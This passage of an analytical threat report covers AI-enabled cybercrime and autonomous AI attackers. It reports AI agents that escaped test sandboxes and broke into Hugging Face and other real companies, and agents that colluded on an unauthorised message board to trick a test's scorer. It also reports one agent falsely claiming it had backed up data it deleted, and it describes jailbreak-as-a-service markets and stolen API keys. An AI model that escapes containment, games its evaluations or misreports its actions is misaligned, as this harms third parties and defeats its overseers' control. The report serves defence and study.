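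AI can reduce the resources an attack requires. TeamPCP used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours, according to Google researchers quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. But attackers who use AI may also have to pay for subscriptions, replace banned accounts and spend time checking a model's output for mistakes.

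Returns may be rising too. Binance Research, part of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, estimated that scams using AI are 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). Binance promotes its own AI defences against scams, so the general claim that AI makes scams more profitable is more credible than the exact multiple.

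### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a gang steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. Its expected profit from one attempt is:

success rate × payout − cost

An attempt succeeds if the victim pays. When people do the work by hand, each attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labour and one victim in 20 pays. With AI agents, each attempt costs $200, but the agents make more mistakes and only one victim in 50 pays.

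| Invented victim | Payout if it pays | Expected profit by hand | Expected profit with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | $5,000 | −$4,750 | −$100 |
| Dental practice | $20,000 | −$4,000 | +$200 |
| Manufacturer | $150,000 | +$2,500 | +$2,800 |
| Hospital group | $1,000,000 | +$45,000 | +$19,800 |

The gang breaks even when the payout equals the cost of an attack divided by its success rate, which is $100,000 by hand and $10,000 with agents. Agents therefore make it profitable to attack victims who could pay between $10,000 and $100,000, even though the success rate has fallen by more than half. The profit averages only $200 per dental practice, but the gang can attack a thousand of them for $200,000. About 20 would pay, bringing in $400,000.

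Automation does not make the hospital group safer. When the payout is above $160,000, the gang expects to earn more per victim by using skilled people than by using agents. A gang with a short list of rich targets would therefore assign its best people to them and leave the smaller victims to the agents.

Modest defences can protect the dental practice. If they cut the gang's success rate from 2 to 1 per cent, its expected profit falls to zero. An AI provider could remove the profit from attacking every such practice at once by banning accounts often enough to add $200 to the cost of each attempt. Neither measure would protect the hospital group. Even at a 1 per cent success rate, the gang would expect to make $9,800 from each attempt on it.

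The example leaves out the risk of arrest and the launderer's cut. It also assumes that the gang knows what each victim can pay, but it may learn this only after reading the victim's accounts.

### Data extortion with Claude Code

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal it called GTG-2002 had used Claude Code to extort organisations with stolen data. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than lock the victims' files. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, sometimes more, and gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay.

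Claude helped at every stage of the attack. It scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped steal passwords and disguised malware as ordinary Microsoft programs. It then sorted the stolen data, which included patient records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents.

Claude also worked on making the attacks more profitable. It analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote notes that mentioned the regulations each victim might have broken. For some victims it drafted a "profit plan", which compared extorting the organisation, selling its data to other criminals and blackmailing individuals named in the files. A human gang could do all this, but reading hundreds of gigabytes of a small victim's paperwork would rarely have been worth its time.

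It is less clear how much Claude decided. The operator gave it a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing, preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic describes the file as only a guide and says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions. But the operator had already chosen extortion and how to rank targets, so Claude acted less independently than the agent that later ran a ransomware attack by itself.

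The operator behaved much as the profit motive predicts. A work summary that Anthropic simulated to illustrate the case lists several companies as abandoned targets before it names a government financial institution as the main focus. The choice of victims was harder to predict. They included churches, which few people would have considered rich targets, because the operator chose opportunistically from scans of systems exposed to the internet. Defenders who consider only their organisation's wealth will miss this risk, because an exposed system can make even a modest organisation easy to attack.

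GTG-2002 also fits the label "organised" poorly, because Anthropic describes a single cybercriminal. It concludes that AI can give one operator the impact of a whole team. Claude did work that a gang might have split between a developer, a seller of access and a negotiator, though the operator would still have needed some way to launder the Bitcoin. If more criminals work like this, analysts will have to define the category by profit motive rather than division of labour.

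Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity. It does not say whether any victim paid, so the operation's income is unknown. Still, if one of the 17 victims had paid the lowest demand, $75,000, that would probably have covered the cost of the AI many times over.

### A zero-day exploit built with AI

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering systems. One of the tool's developers had written in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted its login rules, so an attacker with a valid password could get past the second login check.

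The group planned to attack many victims at once. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's discovery may have prevented the attack. The group's own errors probably interfered too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and a patch for the flaw is now available. The mass attack apparently never took place, so there are no known victims or ransoms.

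Google inferred from the exploit's code that the group had used AI. The script had tutorial-style explanatory notes, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score. A careful human might have produced the notes and the layout, but would have had little reason to make up an official-looking score for a flaw that nobody had yet reported. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google does not believe the group used Gemini, Google's own model.

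Writing an exploit faster saves the attacker some labour, but finding new flaws cheaply would change much more, because a gang that could get another zero-day next month could use up each one in a single campaign. This exploit also needed stolen passwords, so a supply of cheap exploits like it might increase demand for what groups such as TeamPCP steal.

Google's report describes a move towards the "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. One exploit that probably misfired is weak evidence for that, but TeamPCP's credential thefts are stronger. Hultquist was more cautious about another technique, malware that queries an AI model while it runs, and called most of it experimental. Criminals can leave the experiments to others, and Hultquist expected attackers to adopt the technique more widely once they found something that worked at scale.

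### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea rejects the accusation.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises Binance's investigation, which traced the attack back to June. An employee on the team that develops the exchange's wallets, which store and trade crypto, downloaded a programming tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code while interviewing for a job at a fake company.

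On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. The theft began nine days later. Within four minutes, the attackers had moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets, and unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours. Binance said it would repay all affected customers.

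Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, emphasises the first employee, who was trying to install an AI coding tool when a malicious advertisement led to the tampered download. ("Vibe coding" means having an AI write software from a plain description.) But the same trick would have worked on someone installing almost any other program. Binance's AI tool played a more distinctive part in October.

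Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that this tool was the only new part of the hack. In an interview in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he listed the other parts: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He thinks security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, and too little time asking what they can do with the AI tools inside a company.

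Segal's list shows that the attackers could have managed without AI of their own, but not that they did. Binance said the fake recruiter had earned the engineer's trust with a social media account full of personal photos and videos. Landymore wonders whether AI fabricated them, but nobody has shown that it did. Segal's view of the victim's tool is better supported, and Hultquist had warned in May that AI systems would become "a target and a tool" for attackers already inside a network.

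It is unclear how much the tool contributed, because the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and, with enough time, might have reached the wallet developers by another route. If they only used the tool with that engineer's access, the case is closer to misuse of stolen access than to prompt injection. It would count as an AI-versus-AI attack only if an AI system was also doing the attacking.

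Segal's main remedy, which does not depend on AI, is for programmers to run untrusted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. He also notes that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to stay quiet, since reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Companies could promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Segal did not claim that this had happened at Binance.

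### Profit with a state behind it

If the FBI is right, the Binance thieves were state attackers who, like criminals, were after money. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US authorities had already linked TraderTraitor to thefts meant to raise revenue for North Korea.

The months of preparation fit a profit motive, although such patience usually suggests a state. With a 1 per cent chance of success, a payout of $6.3 billion would justify spending up to $63 million on the attempt, so it would have made sense for any gang that could fund the preparation.

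North Korea raises money through remote programming jobs at Western technology companies as well as through theft. Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to get and keep these jobs, although they apparently could not write basic code without it. The regime once had to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could deploy. AI lowered the cost per worker, as it did the cost per dental practice in the worked example. The FBI estimates that these schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes.

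A single theft can involve both state hackers and criminals. In *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, said that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. He said that people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets after the Binance theft. Its co-founder thought that ordinary automation under human oversight was moving the money, rather than an AI agent.

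Under this arrangement, defenders could reduce the state's profit from a theft by freezing accounts, even when the police cannot reach the thieves. Binance's response led to the freezing of about $2.85 billion, a little under half of what the thieves took. Barnhart says the launderers bear the whole risk of a freeze once the funds have changed hands. Launderers who lose money this way will probably offer North Korea less for the next batch.

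Lower returns may not stop North Korea. An ordinary gang can move to easier victims or another kind of crime, but a government under sanctions has fewer ways to earn foreign currency, and its hackers can work beyond the reach of foreign police. Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis firm, holds North Korea responsible for almost 90 per cent of losses from crypto hacks in 2026, Greig reports, so this is the normal case for a crypto exchange. An exchange can use the profit motive to predict what these attackers want, but it should not expect them to give up as early as a gang would.

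## Opportunists who buy jailbreaks and stolen model access

Opportunists want to misuse an AI model but lack the skill to get past its guardrails themselves, so they buy jailbreaks or stolen access. They have no fixed target or lasting aim. The same person might want a batch of phishing emails one week and a fake sexual image of a celebrity the next.

The main thing opportunists have in common is that they buy their access, so the category depends on a market that other people run. Adversaries in other categories also use stolen or jailbroken models. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used other people's API keys for a month, but had a political cause and 42 chosen targets. A ransomware affiliate who rents a jailbroken chatbot is still an organised criminal.

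### What the sellers offer

The simplest product is a jailbreak prompt, text that the buyer pastes into an ordinary chatbot. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions on underground forums and found that members had struggled since late 2024 to find jailbreaks for the main commercial models. The jailbreaks they did find usually worked for a few days or a week, so a buyer who wants longer use needs a seller who keeps replacing the prompt.

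A "dark" chatbot is one that its seller advertises as having no guardrails. It is often a mainstream or open-weight model under a new name. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic academic study of these services, found 14 on sale in 2023 and obtained samples of nine. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT ran on older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT pointed to an openly downloadable model whose makers had left out the guardrails.

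Sellers also offer stolen accounts and API keys for paid models. The buyer gets a better model than most dark chatbots provide, and the key's owner is charged for the usage. The model's guardrails still apply unless the seller has also found a way around them. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in chatbot accounts, along with requests for help in evading bans. Some of these customers had reached their usage limits and just wanted a cheaper premium account.

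Many people with no criminal purpose also buy unauthorised access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models at a discount and in countries the providers don't serve. The providers' terms forbid this, but some buyers are researchers and students who can't get or afford official access.

Buyers in all these markets have trouble checking what they have bought. Sellers of shadow APIs may supply a different model from the one they advertise. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access to any of them. People who can't get past guardrails on their own are also less able to recognise a fake, and they can't easily report the fraud to the police.

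### How the market changed

The first dark chatbot that Lin and colleagues found for sale, CodeGPT, appeared on a hacking forum in April 2023. The number of listings rose from two to 12 over July and August. The best known was WormGPT, whose sellers claimed to have trained it for crime.

The term "jailbreak-as-a-service" dates from the following spring, when Ciancaglini and Sancho (2024) used it in *Back to the Hype* for a new kind of offer they had noticed since their previous survey. Customers got an anonymous connection to a legitimate model, usually ChatGPT, with a promise of privacy and a jailbreak that the seller kept up to date. EscapeGPT was openly advertised as a jailbreak. BlackhatGPT was presented as a new criminal model, but its demonstration video showed a web address that led the researchers to an interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI.

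According to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), the security company Trend Micro had by then found only one real criminal model, WormGPT. Such models were rare because training one from scratch takes far more money and expertise than jailbreaking an existing one. In a 2024 post quoted by Hughes and colleagues, the apparent developers of a much-reported criminal chatbot complained that journalists had made too much of it. They wrote that anyone could get the same results or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

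By the end of 2025, fewer new brands were appearing, and a handful of established sellers had lasted. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, still considered jailbreak-as-a-service the dominant business model. They examined Xanthorox, which cost $300 a month and supposedly ran an uncensored model on its own computers. Their evidence strongly suggested that it passed requests to one or more mainstream models, probably including Google's. Other sellers used the WormGPT name but almost certainly had no connection to the original. One site claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a new unrestricted model, a figure the researchers doubted.

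By contrast, Group-IB, a Singapore-based security company, believes that sellers are moving to models they host themselves, where no AI provider can monitor or disconnect them (*Weaponized AI*, 2026). Its main example is Nytheon AI, a chatbot on sale through Telegram in April 2025. Group-IB confirmed that the chatbot worked and had no ethical restrictions, but the claims about the model's size and local hosting came from the sellers. Xanthorox's seller had made a similar claim about hosting that was apparently false, so sellers' descriptions are poor evidence of a move to self-hosting, though the move may be real.

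It is also unclear whether the market is growing. Group-IB reports that new dark-web threads with AI terms in their titles rose by 371 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Almost all of the rise came in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when Group-IB counted 24,084 such threads. It counted 26,134 in 2024 and 23,621 in 2025. Hughes and colleagues found that talk of dark AI services had declined since early 2024, and Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* also reports a marked fall in forum references to guides and tools for misusing language models. This doesn't necessarily mean that sales have fallen. Recorded Future suggests that criminals have become familiar with the technology, and Hughes and colleagues found that discussion had largely shifted to jailbreaking mainstream models.

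### Prices and volumes

| Product | Price | Year | Source | Does the source sell security products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak instructions | About $30, paid once | 2025 | Group-IB | Yes |
| Dark chatbot subscriptions | $30 to $200 a month | 2025 | Group-IB | Yes |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | 2025 | Ciancaglini and Sancho | Yes |
| Dark chatbot subscriptions | About $65 to $199 a month | 2023 | Lin and colleagues | No |
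| DarkGPT, by the message | $0.78 for 50 messages | 2023 | Lin and colleagues | No |

The academic and commercial figures agree fairly well, which makes Group-IB's range more credible, though one table in its paper starts the range at $50 rather than $30. An ordinary person could pay these prices on a whim. Conventional malware cost more. Lin and colleagues found a computer worm on sale for $399, twice the price of the most expensive chatbot subscription.

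The sellers appear to earn little. Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and counted 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, totaling $28,325. That is less than half the lowest ransom that the extortionist GTG-2002 demanded from a single victim. Group-IB estimates that at least three sellers of dark chatbots were active in 2025, probably with more than 1,000 users among them. If 1,000 people each paid for a subscription in the price range Group-IB reports, the sellers would together earn between $30,000 and $200,000 a month.

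The visible trade in jailbreak prompts appears smaller still. Group-IB counted 108 dark-web and Telegram posts containing or selling jailbreak prompts in 2024, and 106 in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the posts it has collected since 2021 concerned OpenAI's models. A single post can reach many buyers, and private sales leave no public trace, so these counts are a better guide to the trend than to the number of customers.

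Security companies have a commercial reason to make the threat look large, though not all of them do. Group-IB writes that novices can now launch high-impact attacks for the price of a streaming subscription, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant support for this claim among novices. Trend Micro also sells security products, yet its researchers spent much of their 2024 article arguing that criminals were slow to adopt AI.

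Many people who misuse models pay nothing. Besides the 14 commercial services, Lin and colleagues found 198 free chatbots on two public platforms, Poe and FlowGPT, that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. The malicious ones on FlowGPT had an average usage count of 10,603, compared with 3,846 for a sample of popular non-malicious chatbots. Limiting the category to buyers therefore leaves out a large group who behave the same way and are just as unskilled.

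### Storm-2139

Microsoft discovered the best-documented market in stolen access in late July 2024, when it noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants systematically stole keys from several customers, including American companies, and built a service that used them. The service gave users access to OpenAI's image generator through Microsoft's cloud and helped them get around its content filters. It had a simple interface so that "less sophisticated bad actors" could use the stolen keys without writing code.

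Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members of the network Microsoft calls Storm-2139 into creators, providers and users. Creators built the tools. Providers adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and payment. Users made thousands of harmful images, many of them nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. They did not need to break into a company or extort anybody. Many may have wanted only the pictures, so a threat model that covers only attackers motivated by profit, politics or espionage would miss them.

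Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged suppliers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also kept seven alleged end users in the case under pseudonyms. According to Microsoft, four of them had made harmful images, while the other three had gained unlawful access but didn't appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Perhaps those three wanted a free or cheap image generator, in which case they were stealing a service but not trying to defeat its guardrails.

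The seizure alarmed the network's members. Some speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and several people whom Microsoft suspects of belonging to the group emailed the company's lawyers to blame others. Other members published the lawyers' personal details. One sender claimed that a rival's service had more than 3,500 users and might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of computing. The sender had an interest in blaming the rival, so this claim is weak evidence of the network's size.

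The reaction, which Microsoft regards as proof of a powerful deterrent, shows that some members feared identification. It gives little evidence of whether the customers stopped or found another supplier. An earlier case that didn't involve AI provides a better measurement. In December 2023, Microsoft seized the websites of Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60 per cent. That was close to the share of sign-ups Microsoft had been identifying as abusive. Closing a supplier can evidently stop a lot of misuse at once, though an immediate drop doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

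### An adversary or a customer?

There is a case for counting opportunists as part of organised cybercrime. The sellers divide their work much as ransomware gangs do, and ransomware affiliates, like opportunists, buy skills they lack. Microsoft's complaint also supports this. It relies partly on an American law against racketeering and alleges that the four users who made harmful images ran the operation together with the suppliers.

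But an affiliate often owes the developer a share of the proceeds, so both have an interest in the attack succeeding. A dark chatbot's seller gets the same $30 whether the buyer defrauds someone, writes malware that doesn't run or loses interest. The seller can't predict the buyer's target, and often the buyer hasn't chosen one. A defender who knew all about the seller would therefore still know little about whom its customers will attack.

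Recorded Future assesses how opportunists, sophisticated criminals and states would each exploit a hypothetical new AI product with powerful capabilities. It judges attacks by opportunists to be highly likely but mostly a nuisance, with individuals and poorly defended organisations most at risk. It judges attacks by sophisticated criminals to be moderately likely, with a high impact. These different ratings would lead to different defences.

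The strongest reason to keep this category is that opportunists depend on services that others can shut down, sometimes unintentionally. Lin and colleagues found that WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models on 4 January 2024. An intelligence service would have moved to another model, but a customer who had bought one of these chatbots because he couldn't jailbreak a model himself had to find another in a market full of fakes. Account bans, higher prices and the fear of appearing in a lawsuit can also deter someone with only a slight interest.

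This reasoning is most useful to AI providers, which can see the accounts and revoke the keys. A hospital that receives a phishing email can't tell whether the sender bought a jailbreak, used a free one or wrote the message himself, and its defences would be the same in each case. It can therefore treat "opportunist" as meaning any unskilled attacker with no particular victim in mind.

### Models that need no jailbreak

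People who download a model without guardrails don't need to buy a jailbreak. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and March 2026. It found 3,471 originals, each made by deliberately removing a model's tendency to refuse, and 8,164 compressed copies, many of them small enough to run on a home computer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an academic study, had earlier counted 11,598 uncensored models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, and most downloaders may have no criminal purpose, but dark chatbots seem to have few paying customers by comparison.

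Removing guardrails used to require some understanding of how a model works. In late 2025 a free tool reduced the job to one command, and according to 10a Labs the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. AI models that can jailbreak other models may make sellers' expertise even cheaper.

These models are also harder to withdraw than a hosted service, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites even if Hugging Face deletes an original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still considers removal from hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may struggle to find another copy. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models. A host could therefore make uncensored models much less convenient to find by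 acting against a few accounts, though it couldn't recall those already downloaded.

Opportunists still have reasons to pay. Models that run offline are generally slower and far less useful than mainstream ones, and they need considerable computing resources, according to Hughes and colleagues. Ciancaglini and Sancho knew of no downloadable uncensored model as capable as the fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini that they believed powered Xanthorox. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an opportunist who waits a year may be able to download what he would have to buy today. That delay matters little for phishing emails but more for finding software flaws, because defenders may already have used last year's models to find the easy ones.

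Convenience may keep some customers even after the gap in quality stops mattering. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. Of these, 110 mention a connection to Telegram, where someone with no technical knowledge can use a bot by sending it messages. There is also a legal market, in which the company Venice.ai openly sells an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Venice.ai commissioned one of its models from a well-known maker of uncensored models.

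Because that market is legal, a purchase is weak evidence of bad intent. 10a Labs classed 25 per cent of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, since a novelist, a security tester and a fraudster may all want a model that doesn't refuse. If unrestricted models keep improving, this category will probably shrink, leaving mainly people who buy stolen access to the newest commercial models. Those buyers still leave traces in account logs and lose access when the key's owner notices the charges.

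## Autonomous AI attackers

People who buy jailbreaks still decide what to ask a model for. An autonomous AI attacker makes more of the decisions itself, and sometimes it attacks without being asked to. Whether it is a tool or an adversary depends on which decisions it makes and which a person makes.

### Three degrees of autonomy

In the least autonomous case, a human directs each stage and the AI is a tool, however fast it works. The AI may do most of the work, as Claude did for the Chinese group GTG-1002, but a person decides whether to break in and what to steal. If that person is unavailable, the attack stops at the next approval.

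In the second case, a human sets the aim and an agent carries out the attack. The human may choose the victim or leave that choice to the agent. The attack can continue while the human is away, but the human still intended it and stands to gain from it.

In the third case, an agent breaks into someone's system without anyone asking it to, because doing so looks useful for the task its operator gave it. Even the most autonomous grade on Sophos's scale has a human setting the attack's goal, so the scale doesn't cover this case.

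The three cases differ in who wanted the attack and who chose its steps. They can't be distinguished by how much of the work AI does, because an agent might do 99 per cent of it in any of them.

### JadePuffer

The cloud security company Sysdig reported an example of the second case on 1 July 2026. A ransomware operator it named JadePuffer had attacked an unnamed victim in late June. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called the attack the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", in which a language model runs the whole extortion operation.

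The agent got in through an internet-facing server that ran Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, and had a known flaw. It searched the server for passwords, keys to AI services and cryptocurrency wallets, then moved on to its real target, a database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code.

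Clark has good evidence that an AI was doing this. The code was full of notes that explained each step and ranked the victim's databases by value, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The agent also understood and acted on ordinary prose it came across during the attack, which a scanning program would have ignored. After one failed login, it took 31 seconds to submit a correction that fitted that particular failure. The fit matters more than the speed, because an ordinary script can retry faster than that.

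A person still made the most important choices, so the model did not perform the operation entirely by itself. Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it had not found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thought the human directing the model looked distinctly unskilled.

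The handling of the encryption key supports Walton's view. The agent generated a key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developers' documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet. Clark could not tell whether the operator controls that wallet or the model copied the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

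JadePuffer's operator apparently attacked for money, but that motive was a poor guide to how the agent behaved. A victim who reasoned from it might have expected to recover the data by paying, as victims of ransomware gangs often hope to. The agent's own notes were also unreliable. In one, the agent claimed that it had already backed up the databases it was deleting, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

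The credential theft that Google described in September, which took under six hours, also belongs in this category. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled the agents, which fixed faults and changed network addresses without an operator.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

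On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack from beginning to end, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company did not know which model powered the agents, or whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

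The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that the company was testing on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the test in a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet, but the isolation failed. Most of the activity that followed came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

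According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained access to the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's models also broke into four accounts on four public services, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

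Forlini reports that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's detailed account, noticed that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. But the agents copied some private data and moved it through public pages, and the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

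OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate activity in its research systems. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and it told Hugging Face that day. It told the public on 21 July. For most of the five days between the two announcements, Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but not whose AI it was or why it had attacked.

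*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is based on an investigation by two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Around 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some wanted answers to particular tasks, which is the usual explanation for the attack, and others wanted credentials and computing resources that the agents could share.

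Some of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. An operator who gives a persistent model an impossible task and plenty of time is therefore more likely to get this behaviour, regardless of the model's instructions.

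OpenAI argues that its customers face a much lower risk. After the incident, it built a new test and found that the models' propensity to compromise outside infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with the software and standing instructions of its public products. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's settings in one part of its report and to those of Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI doesn't give the rate before or after the drop, so readers can't tell how often the behaviour would still occur.

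A reduction of that size would help a great deal, but running many agents can offset it. If the share of agents that joined the attack had been a hundred times smaller, about seven of the 1,200 would still have joined. This figure is only illustrative, because OpenAI's measure of propensity doesn't measure whether agents join an attack. Even a few agents may be enough, since one agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face and hundreds of others were using its method within hours. Production settings also don't help when a laboratory deliberately removes them for a test.

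SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until somebody corroborated it, because a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises the model. Hugging Face's log now corroborates the intrusion, and an investigation by METR and Redwood corroborates much of what the agents did and why. METR and Redwood did not examine how far the break-in went or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI is still the only source of evidence about how the models behave under production settings.

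### Similar incidents in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them with access.

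A week later, Meta became the third major developer to disclose such an incident (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed three break-ins that had happened in May. *Google agents attack outside companies* (Gibson, 2026) traces them to a test against a fictional company that shared its name with a real one.

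The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that were deliberately given internet access and used it to target real people.

| Tester and model | What the agent did | Known harm | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose web address matched a fictional target's name | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four test runs |
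| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public site for programmers | 15 real systems ran it; the agent used one company's stolen credentials to go further | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Stopped |
| Google, Gemini | Broke into three companies' systems | None, according to Google | Stopped each time, though Google says it took the targets for part of the test |
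| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in an outside service | Reportedly altered the company's internal systems | Unclear |
| AISI, mostly Claude Mythos 5 | Took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | None found | Mixed evidence about whether it knew |

The evidence points to a less widespread problem than the list of developers suggests. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, so both companies' incidents came from one mistake. The attacks were also often simple. In one of Google's cases, the model repeatedly guessed passwords (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*).

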